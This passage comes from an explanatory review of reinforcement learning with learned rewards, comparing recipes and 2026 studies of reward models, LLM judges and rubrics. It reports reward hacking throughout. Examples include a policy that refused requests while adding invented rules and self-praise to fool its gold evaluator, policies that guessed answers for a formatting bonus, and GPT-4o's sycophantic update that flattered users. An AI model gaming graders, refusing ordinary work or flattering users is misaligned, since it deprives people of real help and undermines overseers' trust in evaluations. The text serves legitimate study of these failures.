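The released model shows no such drop. Over the whole second stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. Its scores on two chat benchmarks graded by GPT-4 Turbo also rose, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. The ArenaHard gain is not fully independent of training, because DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the preferences for the helpfulness model. Training and evaluation therefore shared much the same definition of a good answer, although different models applied it.

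In their conclusion, the DeepSeek team warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses". For tasks without a reliable reward, they used supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They describe scaling reinforcement learning further on such tasks as an open challenge.

### Several graders at once

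*GLM-4.5* relies more on combining graders. It builds a set of roughly 5,000 general prompts in 139 narrow categories and scores the responses with both a reward model trained on human preferences and a language model that applies rubrics. Prompts with an objective answer have separate rubrics from those without one. For instruction following, it combines programmed checks, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques.

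They credit this mixture with reducing reward hacking. In a run trained only on instruction following, performance on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and they saw no clear evidence of hacking up to roughly 1,000 steps. This is better evidence than a reward curve alone, but instruction following is an easy case because a program can check many of the constraints, such as a required format. The run also left out the other general tasks. The team shows no run with a single grader, so it is unclear how much the mixture helped.

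The GLM-4.5 team also collected prompts likely to trigger faults that are too rare for ordinary training to fix, such as mixed languages and excessive repetition, and trained on them separately. These faults often affect less than 1% of outputs. If a fault appears in 1% of responses, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no example of it, so a penalty for it has no effect on the updates from those groups. Rare exploits of a reward model are hard to correct for the same reason, and the developer also has to notice them first.

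*GLM-5* (2026), the report on the successor model, removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". (The β = 2 listed for this stage is a threshold for mismatches between the training and inference software, not a KL coefficient.) *GLM-5* also went beyond rule-based rewards in this stage, assigning each domain and data source judge models or other evaluation systems that returned a pass or a fail. A recipe without a KL penalty can therefore use learned rewards even before it reaches open-ended tasks.

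In its general stage, GLM-5 combines rules with two kinds of learned reward, reward models and language models that write an evaluation. The paper reports that reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can exploit them more easily by learning superficial patterns. The language models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Training also uses responses by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. The paper gives no KL setting for this stage.

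Combining graders helps when they make different mistakes. If a reward model overrates a polished but empty answer and a judge gives it a low score, the combined score is closer to the truth. If both overrate it, the combined score is also too high, and the policy can exploit that.

GLM-5's final stage uses no reward. The team used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and sampled a response to each prompt from the policy. Each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the policy's. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the update makes the token less likely. Averaged over the policy's responses, the sum of these advantages is the negative of the policy's KL divergence from the teacher, so the stage pulls the policy toward its teachers.

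The distillation is meant to recover skills that later training eroded, and it should restore reasoning that the general stage damaged. It probably can't remove an exploit learned from the general stage's graders. Each teacher is paired with prompts from its own training set, so on general prompts the policy would learn to imitate the checkpoint that had learned the exploit.

### Rufus-Air and the order of stages

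*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe from September 2026 that is organized around the reliability of the reward. The recipe starts from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning in this order: reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents, web search, and open-ended chat.

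Chang and colleagues order the training stages by how easily the policy can exploit each reward in practice, not by the type of grader, and start with the rewards that are hardest to exploit. Reasoning and coding use answer checks and unit tests, while chat uses a reward model and comes last. Instruction following uses an LLM judge but comes before two agent stages with programmed checks. The model could already follow instructions fairly well, so the team expected the judge to leave little room for gaming, and they saw no serious hacking in that stage.

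They argue that this order shortens the time spent optimizing a gameable reward. That is clearly true of DeepSeek-R1's second stage, where several rewards shared one run and the late start cut the exposure to preference rewards from 1,700 steps to 400. It is less clear for a series of separate stages, because each Rufus-Air reward is used only during its own stage, wherever that stage comes. Putting chat last keeps other stages from building on a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, but it also means that no later stage can undo the exploit. Chang and colleagues report that the order worked and that earlier experiments and their computing budget shaped it, but they do not claim to have shown that it is the best.

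They set the KL coefficient to zero for reasoning and for most of coding. When they extended the coding stage's response limit to 128,000 tokens, they added a coefficient of one millionth "as a stability guard", which is too small to restrain much. They used 0.001 for the web search stage. They don't give a KL setting for instruction following, the other two agent stages or chat, and the appendix table of training configurations has no column for it.

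### Small leaks in the judged stages

The instruction-following stage used 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations, each with a list of conditions. Python functions checked conditions such as paragraph counts, and a language model judged the rest, for example whether a response took into account an allergy the user had mentioned several turns earlier. A response received the reward only if it met every condition.

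The team limited these lists to things a response must do. When they also included desirable extras, with about ten conditions per prompt, the policy began writing long, redundant responses to cover as many conditions as possible. With only the necessary conditions, the average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens to about 3,600 over the 90 steps of training. Extra material no longer increased the reward, and it sometimes broke a condition such as a word limit.

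In the web search stage, the policy answered factual questions by searching and reading pages. Qwen3-32B scored each final answer from 0 to 1 against the known answer, with partial credit for partly right answers. An early version of the reward gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The policy learned to collect this bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it. They also began to require at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A model can still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory, so the team checks for this by reading samples of its work.

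The judge didn't always give the same answer the same score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes information about the size of a response's lead, so a small grading error could count as much as a real solution. Chang and colleagues ran the stage with and without this division, changing nothing else. The version without it had higher pass rates on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the version with it.

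They kept a KL penalty in this stage to control entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty but reached only 0.94 with it. They don't say whether the penalty affected reward hacking.

The 40 steps of training improved results on three search benchmarks by 3.0 to 5.4 points. These tests used a different search engine and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, than the training runs did. A policy that had only learned the quirks of Qwen3-32B or of the training search engine would be less likely to improve on them, so this is fairly good evidence of a real gain.

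### The final stage of Rufus-Air

The final stage trained the policy on open-ended requests, with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model. Answers had grown longer in earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. The team chose online training with GRPO over methods such as DPO so that the reward model would score the policy's own responses.

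The team tried several sets of prompts. The first was HH-RLHF, a public data set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but training on the unfiltered version noticeably weakened other skills, especially coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3, which has more varied tasks, was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts from the instruction-following and agent stages also failed, because the reward model couldn't determine whether a response met complex constraints. The team finally used 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, after removing examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses.

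These failures suggest that developers can limit exploitation by choosing which prompts the reward model grades. A reward model may be reasonably accurate on simple requests but close to chance on complicated ones.

The team also added a length penalty, which lowers the scores of overly long responses but leaves negative scores unchanged. Zero is an arbitrary cutoff for Bradley–Terry scores. If every response to a prompt scores below zero, the penalty has no effect. In the HH-RLHF data, even preferred responses averaged −4.23, and rejected ones averaged −8.41. Rufus-Air's responses may score higher, but the penalty probably acts unevenly across prompts.

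Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29. On Arena-Hard v2, Claude Sonnet 4 judged its answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. Over the stage, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official version of GLM-4.5-Air, which came from the same base model, scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. The team monitored three other benchmarks during the stage, and each changed by at most 1.3 points.

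Claude Sonnet 4 was not used in the training reward, so these results are good evidence that the stage helped. But they cover only the start and end of the stage, so quality could have peaked before iteration 29 or still been rising then.

The team did track the run more closely by scoring responses to Arena-Hard v2 prompts every five steps, but they used the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward. A rising curve therefore shows that the higher scores carry over to new prompts, but it would also rise if the policy had learned to exploit the reward model on those prompts. Only a different evaluator could have revealed overoptimization. The team could have checked for it cheaply by scoring a few saved checkpoints with Claude Sonnet 4.

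### The recipes side by side

The table lists the stages that used learned rewards for some or all of the grading. "Not stated" means the report gives no value for that stage, even if it gives one for another.

| Recipe and stage | Source of reward | KL setting | Length | Hacking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general prompts | Not stated separately; 0.001 in the first stage, with a new reference every 400 steps | 1,700 steps, the last 400 with preference rewards | Yes: reward rose while Codeforces performance fell |
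| *GLM-4.5*, general stage | Rules, reward model, language models | Not stated; the reasoning section excludes the KL loss from the "overall" algorithm | Not stated; about 1,000 steps shown for instruction following alone | No clear evidence in the instruction-following run |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Judge models or other evaluation systems | No KL term | Not stated | None |
| *GLM-5*, general stage | Rules, reward models, language models | Not stated | Not stated | None; reward models described as more exploitable |
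| Chang and colleagues, instruction following | Python checks, LLM judge | Not stated | 90 steps | Nothing serious; long answers when optional conditions counted |
| Chang and colleagues, web search | LLM judge with known answers | 0.001, relative to the start of the stage | 40 steps | Yes: guesses collected a formatting bonus |
| Chang and colleagues, chat | Reward model with length penalty | Not stated | Released at iteration 29 | None in the released run; other prompt sets weakened other skills |

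Stage lengths are hard to compare because a step means something different in each recipe. Rufus-Air's chat stage sampled five responses to each of 768 prompts per iteration, so 29 iterations produced about 111,000 responses. DeepSeek used 512 responses per step in the first stage of R1. At that rate, 400 steps would produce about 205,000 responses, some of them to reasoning problems that the reward models did not grade. The two stages therefore differ much less in responses than in steps. Learning rates and the size of each update also affect how far a policy moves. None of these reports gives the KL divergence at the end of the stage, which would be more informative than the number of steps.

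The absence of reported reward hacking is weak evidence that none occurred. Developers mostly describe the run they released, and they mention a failure if they noticed it and thought it would be useful to others. *GLM-5* describes no test for reward hacking in its general stage, so it may report none because the graders worked well or because nobody looked. Chang and colleagues are unusually open about failed attempts, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full comparisons.

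None of these reports compares response quality with and without the KL penalty in a stage with learned rewards. The Rufus-Air search stage comes closest, but the team gives only the entropy for the version without the penalty. Several teams got useful models from short stages with learned rewards, but their recipes can't show which precaution was responsible or whether a stronger penalty would have given a better model.

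Fully open recipes make it easier for outsiders to repeat a run with a single setting changed and compare the results. *Olmo 3* provides data and code for a set of reinforcement learning runs that start directly from the base model. The runs cover math, code, precise instruction following and general chat, separately and in a mixture.

### An update to GPT-4o

Signs that a learned reward has gone wrong can also appear after release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the update's training used a KL penalty. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare account of how a company added a new reward and then released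 the resulting model.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also cites too much emphasis on short-term feedback as a cause.

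As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has 30% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.82 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so training now reinforces the flattering reply even though neither grader has changed. Adding a grader therefore isn't always a safeguard, because it reduces the relative influence of the existing ones.

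The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse. The Rufus-Air team's held-out curve had the same weakness because it also measured success with the training signal.

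Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the positive user data and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

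OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has published no comparison that isolates the new reward's effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company responded mainly by changing its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behavior, even when A/B results look good.

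## What happens when open-ended tasks are trained against reward models and judges?

Reports on production recipes rarely track quality during training with an evaluator that is not used to compute the reward. Several research teams did so in 2026, and some trained long enough to see effects that a short training stage might miss. The learned reward usually kept rising, while independent measures of quality often peaked partway through training and then fell. In one experiment, the policy also learned to fool the independent evaluator.

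### Judges trained to imitate a gold evaluator

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale adapted Gao and colleagues' design to LLM judges. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores, then used these models as judges in reinforcement learning.

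The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately and were trained only on the gold evaluator's scores. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They were trained first to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and scores, and then by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a judge that missed the gold score by three points received 0.89. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

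The team trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B using GRPO with β = 0 for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and the gold evaluator then both scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out instructions. The training reward was the judge's expected score rather than its most likely score. For example, a judge that gives 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9 produces a reward of 8.4. Two responses whose most likely score is 8 can therefore receive different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal in almost every group.

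Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, much as Gao and colleagues had found for larger reward models, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline. Adding a KL penalty to runs with that judge didn't prevent the hacking either.

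### Agreement on a test set was a poor guide

Before training any policies, the team measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
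| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Hacking |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | High at the end |

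The judge with the highest agreement still led to hacking. It was a non-reasoning judge that received a rubric for each instruction, written by the gold evaluator. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they did not make the fine-tuned judge safe to train against. The two judges with agreement of about 86 had practically identical test results, yet the policies trained on one collapsed under the gold evaluator while those trained on the other ended with high scores.

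The likely reason is that the test responses came from the same pool as the judges' training data, all written by other language models. High agreement on that pool, like a low Bradley–Terry loss, is weak evidence that a judge will agree with the gold evaluator on the unusual responses a policy writes by step 1,000. A judge that has learned how the gold evaluator reasons seems better at predicting its verdicts on those responses too.

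Reasoning alone didn't make a judge good enough. The judge that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, did worse than the long version, which averaged 982, and a medium version with about 200 tokens fell in between. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still led to a decline in gold score, though a milder one than its non-reasoning counterpart. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, led to only small gains. Good reasoning judges also need a lot of compute, because they have to reason about every response the policy samples. Training used as many GPU nodes for the judges as for the policy, and 1,200 steps took around 120 hours.

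### A policy that deceived the gold evaluator

With the good reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused the user's request and added invented rules and praise for its own answer. These additions led the evaluator to score the refusals highly.

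The judges' instructions already included a warning about responses crafted to win a high score, because preliminary runs had produced some. After finding the new strategy, the team rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to target it, but the evaluator still missed it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses different prompts from training and has GPT-4.1 compare two answers side by side instead of scoring one. The Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions, it won only 39.1%.

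A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares responses in pairs, did even better. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again through deception. Training took about six times as long because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Policies that started from Qwen models did not reach these scores, which the team attributes to differences between the base models.

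This is a serious problem for the gold-evaluator method, because the proxy and gold scores both rose while the policy stopped doing the task. An experimenter who looked only at the curves would have recorded a success. In Gao and colleagues' setup, errors that the proxy shared with the gold evaluator already counted as quality, and the judge probably shared more of them because it imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning. If a judge copied the gold evaluator perfectly, the two scores would never diverge, whatever the policy did.

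A falling gold score is still good evidence of hacking, because a policy that is improving has little reason to get worse on a sound evaluator. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of quality, because it is informative only if the evaluator's mistakes differ from the training judge's. The Arena-Hard result suggests that changing the model, prompts and format may not be enough to ensure that. Rufus-Air's chat gains were also measured on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. That training stage sampled about 111,000 responses, whereas the Llama policy's use of its exploit rose sharply after at least 700,000, so there is no particular reason to suspect a similar exploit in Rufus-Air, but someone would have to read the responses to be sure.

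Experimenters can avoid relying on a gold evaluator by deliberately building flaws into the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) injects known biases into a rubric judge, so the experimenters know which behavior counts as an exploit and can identify when it begins. The paper separately studies how easily a policy discovers each bias and how easily it can exploit it. However, planted biases are only as realistic as the experimenter makes them, and it is hard to imagine anyone planting the bias that the Llama policy found.

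### Reward models for counseling and fiction

The judges in that experiment learned from another model's scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead used reward models trained on human preferences. They trained a larger policy, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps of 512 responses each.

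In one task, the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. The separate benchmark was MindEval, in which the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the other task, the policy wrote short stories. The reward model was a public one trained on human preferences between stories, and the benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a judge scores 96 stories on 22 criteria for a final score from 0 to 100.

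In both tasks, the reward kept increasing, but the benchmark score rose and then fell. MindEval peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while EQ-Bench peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

About half of the decline in the MindEval score came from a single criterion, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps, while clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12. A benchmark without that criterion would have shown a much smaller drop.

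The responses became visibly repetitive. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every fiction story came to include the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time has no information about how the others start.

The reward models scored only the final response, but stock phrases spread through the policy's reasoning as well. By the end, 59% of the reasoning traces for stories named the internet forum the prompts came from, up from 1%. This is consistent with GRPO, which reinforces the reasoning along with the response. Baldo and colleagues point out that developers use these traces to monitor models, so the damage could extend beyond style.

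The team also tested whether longer conversations would help. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one with the earlier replies in its context, so it could in principle have penalized the repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell.

### What the KL term in these runs measures

These runs did include a KL term. Baldo and colleagues used the default loss from prime-rl, an open-source training library, and that loss includes the KL regularizer from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In describing the loss, they don't give the regularizer's weight or specify which policy it measures distance from.

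The best available clue is *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which analyzes a "Kimi" loss without saying which Kimi model it belongs to. For each response sampled from the current policy π_t, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(o\mid q)}{\pi_t(o\mid q)} - R(q,o) + b(q)\right)^2$$

where b is a baseline and η sets the size of the step. With the right baseline, the loss is zero when π is proportional to π_t × exp(ηR). That is the penalized optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived, with β = 1/η and with the current policy in place of the fixed reference. In the next round, the new policy becomes the one to measure from.

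Moving the anchor makes a large difference over a whole run. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds would multiply the starting policy's probabilities by exp(10ηR), the same result as a single run with one tenth of the penalty. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, β = 1 kept the flawed response at 0.5%. Ten such rounds would give the same policy as β = 0.1 and raise the flawed response's probability to 97.8%.

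The K2.5 regularizer seems likely to have the same anchor. If so, it limited each step but not the total distance from the starting checkpoint, so the runs were not KL-free, but they also aren't evidence that a reference penalty failed.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a remedy called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties for whatever the policy has started to exploit. Every five steps a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description of the flaw, and only if it finds the flaw in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. The reward becomes

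$$R(q,o) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(q,o)$$

where h_j is 1 if the response shows flaw j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a half-point lead means a 62% chance of being preferred. If a stock opening is worth 0.3 points to the reward model, a response that uses it now loses 0.2 points overall. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

| | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
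|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalized policies scored lower on the reward model, at 0.92 against 1.00 in counseling and 10.93 against 12.19 in fiction, but higher on the benchmarks. Their benchmark scores still fell after peaking, but much less than those of the unpenalized policies.

Over the last 50 steps, Dynalize averaged 3.84 on MindEval and the ordinary run averaged 3.39, a gap of 0.45 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have closed 0.30 points of that gap. The penalties therefore improved on stopping at that checkpoint by about 0.15 points, or by 0.23 if one compares the two runs' best checkpoints. Finding the best checkpoint also requires an outside benchmark, which a developer may not have.

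GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also acted as MindEval's patient and judge, so the evaluation could be biased. The team had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations. Both sets of ratings showed the same early peak and decline without penalties, and Dynalize led late in training by 0.46 and 0.64 points. This removes most of the concern for counseling, but the team did not repeat the check for fiction, and no people rated the outputs in either task.

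The penalties in counseling covered 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length before getting to the point. Without penalties, more than 90% of the final policy's replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two, and the most common habits became less frequent but never disappeared.

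A penalty can only work while some responses still avoid the flaw it targets. If all 16 responses in a group share the flaw, the penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect. Under Dynalize, openings with "Okay" spread just as they did in the ordinary run until a penalty targeted them. If every response had already opened that way, GRPO would have had no better response to reinforce. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't prevent a habit that nobody has seen yet.

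### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

The penalties amount to a list of the reward model's errors, and the team also tried to fix those errors in the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred response had a high reward score and triggered no penalty, while the rejected one triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training samples, trained a new reward model and started again.

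The MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. Most of the habits the proposer found in this run were new. Correcting the reward model's known errors seems to have led the policy to exploit others, and a reward model probably has far more errors than appear in any one run.

The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one. As with the judges fitted to gpt-oss-120b, the test score did not indicate what would happen in training. However, Baldo and colleagues tested only one round of retraining, followed by a fresh run. They did not test the method in *DeepSeekMath*, which retrains the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes.

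### Rubrics and the things they leave out

Many teams have moved from reward models to rubrics because a list of explicit criteria looks harder to exploit than a single score. A rubric reward can go wrong when the judge credits a response for meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or when the criteria leave out something that matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. All the runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value in DeepSeek-R1's first stage, so this kind of hacking also occurs in recipes with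 a KL penalty.

At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. These were apparent gains that the panel did not confirm. With the weak judge, the share rose over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

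The weak judge made ordinary mistakes. It accepted responses that met only half of a two-part requirement, treated implied claims as stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The strong judge made the same mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about one seventh as often.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge run's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge run kept almost all of its gain. However, when judges compared responses without a rubric, the results cast doubt on whether the strong-judge run's quality had kept rising.

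In the strong-judge medical run, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The same reversal appeared on HealthBench, which also consists mostly of things a response should include, so its rising score was not independent evidence of better answers.

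Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics tend to reward. About 90% of the weight in their training rubrics went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether statements are true or penalize unwanted content. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph can raise the reward and rarely lowers it. The Rufus-Air team saw the same incentive when optional conditions made responses longer. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence is a correlation, and nobody reweighted the rubrics to test the explanation. It is still plausible, because it's much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong.

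They also describe a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the average log-probability per token it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it presumably can't reveal what the rubric omits.

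*Rubric Dropout*, whose medical run peaked at step 240, randomly drops some of the rubric's criteria at each training step to make the rubric harder to exploit. It drops the same criteria for every response in a group so that their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. With about half of the criteria dropped, the largest policy's gold score over steps 400 to 600 averaged 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% without dropout, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%.

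Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria ask for the same thing and the trainer drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With dropout, the science run still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored 67.5%, far above the dropout run's late average. A developer with access to a gold judge would gain more from stopping at the right time than from using dropout, but the gold judge in this study cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

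### Gains that other evaluators confirmed

The strongest evidence that rubric training can work comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), because people did the evaluation. Machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their annotations, give or take about five points. They scored the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 before training. They noted that the trained model's plans often had more rigorous evaluations, while the earlier plans tended to be vague or to ignore explicit constraints. The improvement is moderate, but it is hard to explain as an exploit of the training judge.

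*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them, using a rubric distilled from subject experts. Two judges from different model families then rated the answers from 1 to 10 with access to a reference answer but not the rubric, which avoids the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found with HealthBench. Results improved on all three measures that were independent of the training judge, and at every rubric weight the team tried.

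*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a smaller gain on its target task and losses on some other tasks. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents, using rubric rewards and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Accuracy on the target benchmark, CL-bench, rose from 22.8% to 24.6%. A Qwen model graded the training answers and GPT-5.1 graded the benchmark, but both used the benchmark's grading prompt. During the same training stage, accuracy on abstract puzzles fell from 63.8% to 51.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 18.6% to 9.2% on ARC-AGI-2, while some other skills improved, including graduate-level science questions. Testing only the target task would have missed these declines, which resemble the fall in Codeforces performance that DeepSeek saw with its helpfulness reward.

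These three results compare models only before and after training, so they can't show whether quality peaked partway through and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run would also have shown an improvement on HealthBench in such a comparison, since it still ended above its starting score.

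## How does a policy find the errors of a judge that checks answers?

Some tasks have a correct answer that a rule can't reliably recognize. The answer to a physics question may be a formula, a quantity with units or a short explanation, and a correct response can express it in many ways. For these tasks, developers show an LLM judge the known answer and have it decide whether the response matches. In several training runs, the policy stopped solving problems and submitted empty or formulaic text, which the judge marked as correct. This happened even though comparing two answers looks much safer than grading a poem.

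### What rules reject

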